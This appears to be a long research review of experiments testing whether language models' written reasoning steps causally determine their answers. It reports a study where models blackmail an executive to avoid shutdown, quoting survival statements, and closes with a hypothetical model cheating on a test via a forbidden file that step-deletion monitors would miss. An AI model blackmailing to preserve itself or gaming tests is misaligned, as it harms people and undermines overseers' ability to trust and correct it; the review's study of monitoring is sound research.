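- BS = max(SH, BH)

In the story, every variable equals 1 except BH (Billy's rock hits), which is 0. If we set only ST (Suzy throws) to 0, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so the modified definition lets us hold BH at 0 while we remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then doesn't shatter, so [ST ← 0, BH ← 0](BS = 0) is true and her throw is a cause by itself. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does.

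The same method works for a reader that can multiply. Let K = 1 if the reader copies 408 from A, and M = 1 if it does the multiplication itself. It copies when A is present and multiplies otherwise, so K = A and M = 1 − K. Deleting A changes M from 0 to 1, and the reader still gets the answer. If we hold M at its actual value of 0, the reader doesn't get the answer when A is deleted, so A is a cause. For a reader that always multiplies and ignores A, the actual value of M is 1. If we hold M at 1, the reader still gets the answer when A is deleted, so A is not a cause. These two readers respond identically to every possible deletion, so an experimenter has to observe or change what happens inside the model to tell them apart.

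### Direct and total effects

A step's direct effect on the answer is its effect when all other steps are held fixed. Its total effect also includes its effect through later steps. Deleting the step and leaving the others unchanged measures the direct effect, while deleting it and regenerating everything after it measures the total effect.

To compare them, suppose a model can multiply in writing but not in the moment before it answers. Let B now stand for any second written source of 408, and assume that C is always present. The three structures differ only in the rule that determines B:

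| Structure | Rule for B | Delete A, freeze the rest | Delete A, regenerate the rest | Delete A, keep B out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | B = A | no change | answer lost | answer lost |
| Overdetermination | B = 1 | no change | no change | answer lost |
| Preemption by a written step | B = 1 − A | answer lost | no change | answer lost |

The first two tests can identify all three structures only when used together. They fail when the backup is a hidden calculation instead of a written step, because both then give null results, as they do for overdetermination and for a trace that was never needed.

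Bogdan and colleagues measured both kinds of effect between sentences in their twenty traces. For the total effect, they had the model rewrite the trace from a given sentence onwards and checked which later sentences still appeared. For the direct effect, they kept the text fixed, stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. Attention is the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. We would expect this if many effects run through intermediate sentences, since nearby sentences have fewer of them in between. Sampling noise and the unusual state that blocked attention puts the model in would also weaken the correlation.

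In *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) isolated an indirect effect. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept only the opening sentences of the trace, and had the model continue 100 times, so the hint could influence the answer only through the sentences they kept. As they kept more sentences, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually instead of jumping at any one sentence. Tests of single sentences can miss most of an influence when each sentence contributes only a little.

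### Regenerating the rest of the trace

The choice between forcing an answer and letting the model continue changes which steps look important. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations shifted the answers most when they forced an answer after each sentence, but plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effects when they let the model continue. A calculation often follows from a plan made earlier, so a model that loses the calculation can redo it.

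One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first works towards the wrong answer, 20, because each of the five digits normally takes four binary digits. In sentence 13 it begins to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19. Continuations that include this sentence are correct far more often than those that start just before it. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 doesn't show this improvement, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

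A regenerated sentence may say the same thing as the one it replaces. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only continuations whose new sentence differs enough in meaning from the original. They measure this difference with a separate language model that converts sentences to numerical representations. The preceding text often constrains calculations so much that few of the 100 continuations qualify, and the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than ten. The method thus has the least data on the steps that a model is most likely to restore. The filter also checks only the replacement sentence, so the removed content can return later in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues list overdetermination and error correction among the problems they leave unsolved.

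Its measurements between sentences could still help distinguish the three structures. In one trace, the model counts how often the digits 4 and 8 appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Stating the total number of 4s made the model less likely, by 0.22, to later recheck the 4s in the hundreds place. Stating the difference between the two totals made the same check more likely, by 0.23. If a later step supplies the same result as an earlier one, a negative effect suggests preemption, because the model writes the later step more often when the earlier one is missing. A positive effect suggests restatement, and an effect near zero suggests overdetermination.

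The largest of these regeneration experiments tested how well models recover from damage to their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) studied nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and applied one of seven changes there, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. The model then continued the trace eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

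Most models nearly always recovered. QwQ-32B solved 99.8% of logic problems after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between each wrong step and the next. The accuracy of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage even though it preserved the content. It removed expressions of doubt such as "Wait", and the models then expressed less doubt themselves.

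The Wikipedia test comes closest to deletion with regeneration, since it replaces a reasoning step with irrelevant text. A correct answer afterwards does not show that the replaced step contributed nothing. QwQ-32B's traces grew 167% longer on average after the replacement, not counting the inserted passage. Some of the extra text was probably a backup that the model would not otherwise have written, so measuring only accuracy would miss the preemption.

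von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's damaged trace. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model succeeded on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, little better than the 65.3% it managed with its own traces. Recovery thus depended much more on which model continued than on the text it started from. The problems were also ones that every model had already solved, so some answers may not have depended on the earlier text at all.

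### Keeping removed content from returning

If a model restores what the experimenter deletes, the experimenter can keep deleting it. Macar and colleagues did this in a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the system down. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models.

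For each sentence, they regenerated the trace from where the sentence began and looked for its closest match in the new text. If the match was close enough, they regenerated again from the match, repeating this until the content stopped returning. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then measured the sentence's importance using only continuations in which its content never reappeared.

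When each sentence was removed only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the removed content was also kept from returning, plans for blackmail stood out. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal and had almost no effect on the decision. Plans were harder to remove, but removing them had large effects.

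Keeping a backup out of the regenerated text is like holding Billy's rock at "did not hit". The comparison is exact only if the backup was absent from the original trace. If the original contained a restatement of the deleted sentence, this method jointly deletes both, so it tests whether the content matters anywhere in the trace, not whether that particular sentence does.

The method also selects unusual continuations, which may exaggerate the importance of plans. When a continuation never mentions a plan to threaten the executive, the model has often decided against blackmail for some other reason. The missing plan would then be a result of the decision, not its cause.

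Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a similar restriction to prune traces. They replace a step, generate several continuations, and require the new text to differ in meaning from both the original step and everything that followed it. A validation model V then scores each of the k continuations. The score for the step is

PNS ≈ 1 − (1/k) Σ V(continuation).

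PNS is Pearl's "probability of necessity and sufficiency", the chance that the answer is right with the step and wrong without it. If the original trace always gives the right answer, PNS is the chance that the answer is wrong after the step is replaced, which the formula estimates. The procedure goes through the steps in order and drops those that score below a threshold.

With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning cut the average trace on GSM8K from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME contest problems, it cut the average only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. But DeepSeek-R1's much longer traces on the same contest shrank from 158 steps to 68, so a long enough trace can evidently contain redundant steps even when the problem is difficult. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because the pruning procedure uses the correct answer.

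A low PNS means that the model can reach the answer another way, though it may still have used the step in the original trace. The new text must also differ from everything that followed the step, so the test can exclude later checks as well as the step itself. In the worked example, if a continuation may not repeat check B, A could score as necessary even though deleting only A and keeping the rest of the text fixed is harmless.

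### Substituting a wrong value

Replacing a correct number with a wrong one can reveal which source a model uses. Suppose A now gives the product as 418, while a later copy still gives 408. An answer of 899 indicates that the model used A, while 889 indicates that it used the copy or calculated the product itself. Deletion cannot show this, because every source gives the same number.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They put 256 of the traces in a fixed format to make them comparable. For 111 + 435, the trace contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The number 511 appears twice, first as a result and then as an input to the next sum. They changed one or both copies to 611 and checked whether the model's next sum changed from 541 to 641.

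| Number changed | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The two copies behave like a redundancy set. Changing only one usually has no effect, but changing both always does. The same pattern holds for the final sum, which the trace states twice. Altering only the last statement never changed the model's answer, but when both were altered, the answer followed the alteration 99.2% of the time.

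The model also seems to use a third source. In another test, changing the first 511 and the earlier text it came from, but not the second 511, made the next sum follow the change 19.5% of the time. When only the second 511 was changed, the sum followed it 21.1% of the time. If the model always followed one side or the other, these rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to about 41%. In most of the remaining cases, the model probably worked out the correct sum from the original question.

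A wrong number can also mislead a model that never needed the right one. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error in one step, removed all later steps, and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. The drop may come from the error or from the missing steps. Gemma-2-9B, which answered 99% of a set of logic problems correctly, on average became more confident in the correct answer after both changes.

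Models may also respond differently to text they would not have written themselves. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. On mathematics problems, however, handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately afterwards 9% of the time, compared with 32% for the model's own sentences. Unnatural edits therefore do not always have weaker effects, and the blackmail results may not carry over to the mathematical traces that most deletion experiments use.

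### Switching between routes

Kang and colleagues also looked for preemption inside the model. Changing the second 511 to 611 altered the next sum only 21.1% of the time. Perhaps the model did not normally use this number, or perhaps it did but switched to another source when the number looked wrong.

The researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other addition problems with no errors. They then changed the written number as before, but forced the model to use one of these normal patterns. The next sum now followed the change 73.3% of the time. When they instead used patterns from problems that did contain an error, as a control, the rate was only 14.7%, so imposing a pattern from another problem does not explain the increase. The model seems to usually rely on the written number, but to attend elsewhere when it encounters an error.

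This experiment resembles the Halpern–Pearl treatment of Suzy and Billy. There, the modeller removes Suzy's throw while holding Billy's rock at "did not hit". Kang and colleagues change the written number while keeping the model's attention roughly as in an undisturbed run. Both methods keep the backup from taking over, which reveals the effect of the original cause.

A second experiment supports this interpretation. It left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations for the number, one layer at a time. Activations are the numerical values that a model computes for each token at each layer. When the replacement was in layers 5 to 19, the next sum usually reflected it. In earlier layers it usually did not, perhaps because the model could still detect the error and adjust in the layers that followed.

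The evidence for switching is weaker at most steps other than this sum, which Kang and colleagues chose for the main experiment. At one of the two final statements of the answer, imposing normal attention even reduced the effect of the change. The model also often gave substantial probability to both the original and the altered result. This suggests that several routes operate at once and an error changes their relative weight, so the model may combine overdetermination with preemption.

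When the model continued after an error, it usually corrected the mistake openly. Two annotators found this in 73% of 60 continuations. In another 13%, the model carried the error through the calculation and then gave the correct answer without explanation. In 10%, it added a step to compensate, for example by rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. A test that records only the final answer would treat all of these as null results, though the model reached the answer in different ways.

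### Text edits that overstate a step's role

Hidden backups make steps look less important than they are, but text edits can also make steps look more important than they are. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with changes to internal activations on the same steps. Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among invented words, using facts of the form "The r of X is Y". The model writes each intermediate word and then the answer. For each step, they prepared an alternative word that would lead to a different, known answer.

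The text test replaced the word in the trace with an alternative, removed everything after it, and let the model continue. The activation test used activation patching, which left the visible word alone but replaced its activations with those from a run in which the model had written the alternative. Either test counted as a success only if the model gave the predicted new answer.

In Qwen3-4B, text edits succeeded in 88.2% of 873 cases and activation patches in 76.9% of 851. Among matched cases, 111 answers changed only under the text edit and 14 only under the patch. The gap was largest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points for chains of two lookups and 7 for chains of six. The overall gap was similar in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where text edits succeeded in 67.6% of cases and patches in 54.8%.

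Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's answer depends on its written steps. A model that reads an edited trace may follow the new word even if it would have found the answer some other way in the original run. For example, it might have worked out the whole chain internally before it wrote the step.

But patches may also understate this dependence. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the original fact in the prompt, the answer changed only 83% of the time, although that fact should determine the step. That is lower than the success rate for text edits, so some of the gap probably comes from the limits of patching. A patch at the eighth layer also leaves the original word in the text and in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still use it. The true figure may therefore lie between 76.9% and 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane note that a text edit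 is visible to the model, while a patch is not.

In the addition experiments, by contrast, patches in the middle layers had more effect than text edits. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS-20B could check a written number against its own arithmetic and return to the original question. In the lookup problems, the model mostly continued from whatever word was written. Whether a text edit overstates or understates a step's role therefore depends partly on whether the model can reach the answer another way and detects the error.

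### Comparing results across methods

It is tempting to set the 88.2% from these text edits against the finding by Zhai and colleagues that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable. One figure seems to show that nearly every step matters and the other that hardly any do. But the experiments hold different things fixed:

| Intervention | What stays fixed | What it can detect | What can mislead |
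|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion from frozen text | all other steps | direct effects | copies, independent derivations and hidden calculations |
| Deletion or replacement with regeneration | earlier steps | effects through restatements | independent derivations and newly written backups |
| Regeneration with the content kept out | earlier steps and the absence of the content | all three structures, if the backup is written | hidden calculations and unusual continuations |
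| Wrong value | earlier steps, and sometimes later ones | which source the model follows | switching to another route, or following a number it did not need |
| Activation patching | the visible text | use of a step inside the model, and hidden backups if attention is also frozen | other copies and incomplete patches |

Deleting a step can leave the answer unchanged even when changing the step's value would alter it. Suppose a trace states that 17×24 = 408, repeats "So the first product is 408", gives 481 for the other product and adds the two to get 889. If an experimenter deletes the first statement and keeps the rest of the text fixed, the answer is still 889 because the copy remains. If the experimenter instead changes the first statement to 418, removes everything after it and lets the model continue, the model copies 418, calculates 481 as before and answers 899. The first statement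 therefore has no direct effect on the answer, but it does affect the answer through the copy.

Deleting a step removes information that the model may be able to recover, while replacing a value with a wrong one gives the model false information that it could follow.

The tasks also differ. In the lookup problems, each word is the starting point for the next lookup, and there is little reason to restate or check it, whereas mathematical traces contain many repetitions and checks. An experimenter would have to apply both methods to the same traces, with the same rule for dividing them into steps and the same definition of a changed answer, to measure how much of the gap between 88.2% and the low rates from deletion comes from the method.

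## Experiments that test one step at a time

Three studies from 2026 tested frozen text and concluded that models do not need much of what they write before answering. Their main experiments delete one step, all steps but one, or everything after some point in the trace. Most other combinations of deletions remain untested, including those that would show whether the deleted steps can replace one another.

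### How rare critical steps are

Zhai and colleagues looked for critical steps in traces from four open models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each model attempted 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500 three times. The researchers analyzed only the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that reached the right answer, deleting one step at a time.

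| Model | Critical steps on MATH-500 | Critical steps on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 of 743 (8.3%) | 0 of 698 (0%) |
| QwQ-32B | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) | 38 of 1,240 (3.1%) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) | 11 of 248 (4.4%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) | 76 of 856 (8.9%) |
| All four | 80 of 8,507 (0.9%) | 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) |

Three of the models have a lower percentage of critical steps on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, although the MATH-500 problems are harder. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to length, since each step is a smaller part of a longer trace. But that would lower only the percentage, not the number of critical steps per trace, which also seems to fall. Dividing the number of tested steps by the average trace length suggests that the deletions covered about 400 traces in all. On this estimate, QwQ-32B's traces had about 0.7 critical steps each on GSM8K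 and 0.05 on MATH-500. Harder problems should make a model more dependent on its trace, so the drop may mean that the longer traces contain more substitutes. The evidence is weak, because the counts are small and DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern.

Excluding DeepSeek-R1, the models' roughly 160 MATH-500 traces contained only 18 critical steps, so at least 140 traces had none. Each of these traces either contains a redundancy set or was not needed to solve the problem. Nikankin and colleagues also found that deleting one step rarely matters. They attribute this to redundancy, having already removed problems that the model could solve without reasoning. Zhai and colleagues did not remove such problems or report a baseline without traces.

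Each model most likely judged its own shortened traces, because the paper describes essentially the same prompt for deletion as for truncation, in which the model completes its own answer. But the paper also calls a step critical if removing it flips "the judge's answer", and "judge" can also mean GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model the researchers used as an outside check.

### Short openings and short endings

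In their main result, Zhai and colleagues could cut between 61% and 93% of the average trace from the end, depending on the model and benchmark, and still get the right answer. For QwQ-32B and Qwen3, the first step alone was enough in more than half of the traces on both benchmarks.

They also kept other parts of 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model. The last 5% of the steps was enough to produce the right answer for every QwQ-32B trace, and endings were enough at least 96% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Openings did worse in this test: they had to cover at least half the trace to produce the right answer 75% to 85% of the time.

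If the opening and the ending are each enough, the trace has two sufficient sets with no step in common. A monotone trace like this can't have any critical steps. Overdetermination predicts this pattern, which fits the 3 critical steps out of 2,604 for QwQ-32B, but both results also have simpler explanations.

The opening steps of a trace may be enough because the model can answer from the question alone. The figures by difficulty suggest that this happened often on easy problems. At the lowest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, Qwen3 needed an average of 1.0 opening steps, the smallest number the measure allows. At the highest level it needed 30.5. In one 45-step trace that converts a number between bases, every shorter opening failed. It is therefore plausible that the model never needed the trace for many of the easy problems, but this cannot explain all of the hard ones.

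The ending of a trace may be enough because it contains the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems and introduced errors into the last third of each. This lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line that stated the final answer, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the last third had come from that line.

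In another test, Garcia kept the correct reasoning but put a wrong answer on the last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. QwQ-32B might therefore reject the answer on a last line that contradicts the rest of its trace. But when the model is given only the ending, nothing contradicts the stated answer, and the model can copy it. The ending would then restate earlier work rather than derive the answer a second time.

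A trace that the model never needed but that states the answer at the end would thus produce the same results as a trace with two independent derivations. To tell them apart, an experimenter would first have to ask the question with no trace, then remove every statement of the final answer before testing the ending. Zhai and colleagues kept only the middle of a trace and found higher accuracy than with an opening of the same length, so support for the answer is not confined to the two ends. But they had no baseline without a trace, so some of that support may come from the question.

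The opening and ending tests may also have used different models to answer from the partial traces. When QwQ-32B was forced to answer from its own partial traces, it needed less than a tenth of the steps in more than 70% of its MATH-500 traces. That is hard to reconcile with the later comparison, where openings had to reach half the trace, unless GPT-4o-mini gave the answers there. A set of steps is sufficient only for a particular model, so an opening that is enough for QwQ-32B and an ending that is enough for GPT-4o-mini do not give either model two routes to the answer.

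Comparing the two readers gives some evidence about hidden calculation. On GSM8K, Qwen3 could do without 91% of its average trace, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only 34% of the same text. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also have solved the problems itself, since its prompt lacked the instruction, given to GPT-4o-mini, to use only the reasoning provided.

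### Are the extra steps idle?

Zhai and colleagues also offer a theory of why traces are so long. In their model, a problem requires K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. Training rewards any trace with at least K successful attempts, whatever its length. Checks and reformulations count as "idle" steps that contribute nothing.

From this they claim to prove that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal. They overlook the strategy of stopping after the K-th success, which takes K/p attempts on average and earns the reward with probability 1. The theorem holds only if the model cannot tell which of its attempts succeeded. Real models often can't, which gives them a reason to keep going in case they have made a mistake they didn't detect.

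The same theory shows why a null result does not prove that a step is idle. Suppose K successful steps are enough and a trace contains K + 1. Deleting any one of them leaves K, so no step is critical even though every one made progress. Deleting an idle step also gives a null result.

The data suggest that repetition is common. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before it has finished. Such restatements naturally belong to redundancy sets.

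An engineer who wants to shorten a trace can still rely on the truncation results, since it does not matter to the user whether the model used the removed text. Someone monitoring the model can conclude only that, in most of these traces, the answer does not depend on any single step, and cannot tell from these results which steps are safe to ignore.

### From "dispensable" to "decorative"

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar results. The first version of their study covered ten models and four tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, GSM8K, sorting news stories by topic, and medical exam questions. The expanded version, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, covers sixteen models and adds common-sense and science questions. The researchers asked each model to think step by step, treated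 each sentence of the response as a step, and measured three things:

- **Necessity:** the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer.
- **Sufficiency:** the share of steps that recover the answer when the model sees no other step.
- **Order sensitivity:** the share of random reorderings that change the answer.

Most models had low necessity and high sufficiency. On film reviews, deleting a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time, while a single sentence was enough 98.2% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 on medical questions, the figures were 1.7% and 88.9%. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when necessity is at most 30% and sufficiency is above 50%. They conclude that such explanations describe reasoning the model did not perform.

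They consider the objection that a model might have several valid routes to the answer, but reply that if any one step is enough, the model is not combining information across steps the way real reasoning would. They add that reordering the steps hardly ever changes the answer (0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 on film reviews), which would be surprising if the routes depended on the order of the steps. They concede that only a study of the model's internals could settle the question, and that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be too high.

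We can conclude little from these three measures alone, as the worked example shows. In the table below, the second trace contains steps A, B and C plus another source of 481. The third trace answers a simpler question, 17×24, by stating 408 three times.

| Trace | Can the reader multiply? | Necessity | Sufficiency | Order sensitivity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | no | 33% | 0% | 0% | context dependent |
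| A, B, C and a check on C | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | random guess |
| 408 stated three times | no | 0% | 100% | 0% | decorative |
| A, B, C | yes | 0% | 100% | 0% | decorative |

The last two rows have identical scores, but the third reader fails without its trace and the fourth does not need one. The third reader is also a counterexample to the defence based on sufficiency, because it never combines steps but can only have gotten 408 from the text. High sufficiency rules out longer routes that each need several steps, but the answer can still be overdetermined by many one-step routes.

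Order sensitivity is zero in every row, including the first, where the reader has to combine two results. Order would matter if the reader had to carry out the steps in turn, but when each step already contains its result, the reader only has to find the results. Another problem appears in the second row, where adding a correct check moves a trace from "context dependent", which Basu and Chakraborty count as genuine reasoning, to "random guess".

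Prior knowledge explains their results equally well, because the prompt for the sufficiency test includes the original question as well as the one remaining step. One of their examples is a review that reads, in full, "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 called it negative when given the review and any one sentence of its own analysis, but it would presumably have done the same given the review alone.

The expanded version partly fixes this by adding a no-trace baseline, in which each model answers 100 questions per task directly. The label "decorative" now also requires that the trace raise accuracy by no more than 20 percentage points. This cut-off is generous. The label can still apply when a trace raises accuracy by 15 points, even though the model then needs the trace on at least 15% of the questions.

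Their comparison of small and large models supports the explanation from prior ability. On GSM8K, necessity averaged 55% for models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, but was below 11% for most of the larger ones. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, uses 7 and sells the rest for $2 each. When the researchers removed the subtraction from the trace of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, it answered $32, the price of all 16 eggs. Claude Opus wrote two steps, first finding the 9 remaining eggs and then multiplying 9 by $2, and it still answered $18 when either was removed. It could have relied on whichever step was left, since the second contains the answer and the first leaves only an easy multiplication, so this result alone doesn't show that Claude ignored both. But a model this capable can probably solve the problem from the question.

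The relation between model size and dependence on written steps reverses when the model cannot draw on prior knowledge. In the lookup problems of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, which use invented words, the larger of two Qwen models depended more on its written steps. Replacing a step's activations redirected the larger model's answer about 75% to 79% of the time at every chain length. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. These percentages are not comparable with those for GSM8K because they come from changing steps instead of deleting them. Still, a larger model clearly does not automatically depend less on its steps.

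Basu and Chakraborty also measured attention to the trace in the early and late layers of two open models. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, attention fell between early and late layers by 20% on GSM8K, where necessity was 55%, and by 33% on medical questions, where necessity was 3%. They take this as internal evidence that the model makes little use of decorative steps. However, in an 8-billion-parameter model, attention fell by 23% on GSM8K, close to the smaller model's 20%, although necessity was only 5%. We would expect this if the larger model still used its steps without needing any particular one, though attention to a step does not prove that the model uses it.

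### When high necessity is an artefact

The exceptions in this study seem encouraging for monitoring. Deleting a sentence changed the answer of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks, and 24% of the time on medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty attribute such results to reinforcement learning on reasoning.

The figures for film reviews make this hard to believe. With only two possible answers, random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but a single step recovered o4-mini's original answer 1.6% of the time. Many of its responses, like Kimi-K2.5's without a trace, therefore probably contained no usable answer. o4-mini's hidden reasoning may have used up a limit on output length.

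A similar error occurred elsewhere in the study. The program that extracted answers for the news task at first picked up topic words that a model had only mentioned in passing. Correcting the program raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still shows a suspicious combination of low accuracy (42%) and high necessity (65%) on medical questions, where Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were right 89% to 94% of the time.

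The missing control would keep every step in its original order. If the answer changed even then, the new prompt or random variation would be responsible. The reordering test comes closest to this control because it removes nothing. For MiniMax-M2.5, the first version's clearest case of genuine reasoning on film reviews, deleting a sentence changed the answer 37% of the time, and reordering the sentences changed it 38% of the time. The order in which a review's good and bad points are listed should hardly matter. For Nemotron-Ultra on GSM8K, the figures were 89% and 91%. Much of the apparent dependence on individual steps may therefore be instability in the answers.

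Basu and Chakraborty suggest that organisations test a model before relying on its explanations, and treat the explanations as mere illustration if necessity is below 10% and sufficiency is above 90%. A model that states one decisive observation in several sentences would fail this test, while a model whose answers vary at random could pass. The results still support the narrower finding that these explanations often contain no individually necessary sentence. Showing that they are decorative requires deleting the whole explanation for the same questions. If the answer then changes, sentences can be deleted in combination to find which can replace one another.

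### Steps written after the answer has settled

Scalena and colleagues avoid the baseline problem by dropping traces that a model did not need. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They forced the model to answer after each sentence of a trace and recorded its confidence. The sentence with the largest rise in confidence marks what they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest.

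Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Long tails are also common in other models. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models and five benchmarks, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the forced answer first matched the final answer.

Both studies locate this point by looking back from the final answer, which affects what the tail can contain. Suppose a model settles on 899, checks its work, finds the mistake and changes its answer to 889. The largest rise in confidence in 889 then comes at the correction, so the check lies before the boundary. A check ends up in the tail only if it doesn't change the answer. The tail therefore rarely changes the answer partly because of how the researchers define it.

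A check in the tail might still have produced the answer if the earlier steps had been wrong or missing. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before and after the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's traces for AIME 2025 problems. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same when they altered 20% or 50% of the numbers on one side of the boundary.

| | Later steps intact | Later steps altered | Later steps removed |
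|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier steps intact** | 100% | 95% and 72% | 100% |
| **Earlier steps altered** | not tested | not tested | 61% and 27% |

The researchers compare 95% with 61% and conclude that the steps before the boundary matter much more. But the model still had the intact earlier steps when they altered the later ones, whereas when they altered the earlier steps, they also removed the later ones and any backup those provided. The fair comparison is the bottom-left cell, with errors before the boundary and an intact tail after it. If more than 61% of answers survive there, the tail is a backup for what came before. The True Thinking Score includes a test like this for single steps, but not for a whole tail.

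The endings tested by Zhai and colleagues suggest that the tail would often be enough to produce the answer. This might be only because the tail states the answer, so the experimenter should also run the test with those statements removed. If the tail still works, it contains a substitute derivation. If it doesn't, the later steps were restating a conclusion that the earlier ones had produced. The tail could fairly be called "epiphenomenal" only if it also failed with its answer statements in place, and even then only with respect to the forced answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the tail has no function, since it may affect the model's confidence or its later turns in a conversation.

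Experimenters also need to place the boundary carefully. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* describes a trace in which the probability of the answer jumps from 0 to 1 at the sentence "Therefore, the minimum value is 16," although the inference that produced 16 came earlier. Forcing an answer can therefore attribute the whole jump to the sentence that states a result and none of it to the sentence that established it.

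An engineer can decide whether saving tokens justifies the lost accuracy without knowing why the end of a trace was removable. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect from a model's activations when the answer has settled. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first such signal kept 89% of the full trace's accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. On logic puzzles, stopping early cut accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens.

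Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "but" open sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so they are poor evidence that a model is still undecided. A monitor still needs to check the text after the boundary, because errors there can change the answer.

A long tail also doesn't show that the trace as a whole was unnecessary. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares when a model settles on an answer internally with when the answer appears in the text, across nine models and seven benchmarks. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps on average, and 58.0% of the mismatches came after the model had settled. But agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. A trace can therefore be useful to the model even if it misleads readers about when the model settled on its answer.

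### What a monitor can conclude

Suppose a model finds the expected answer to a test in a file it was not supposed to use. Its trace contains the sentence "The file lists 889" and, later, "889 matches the file, so I can submit it." Deleting either sentence alone leaves the answer at 889. A monitor that discards every step whose deletion doesn't change the answer would therefore discard both sentences, which are the only evidence of cheating.

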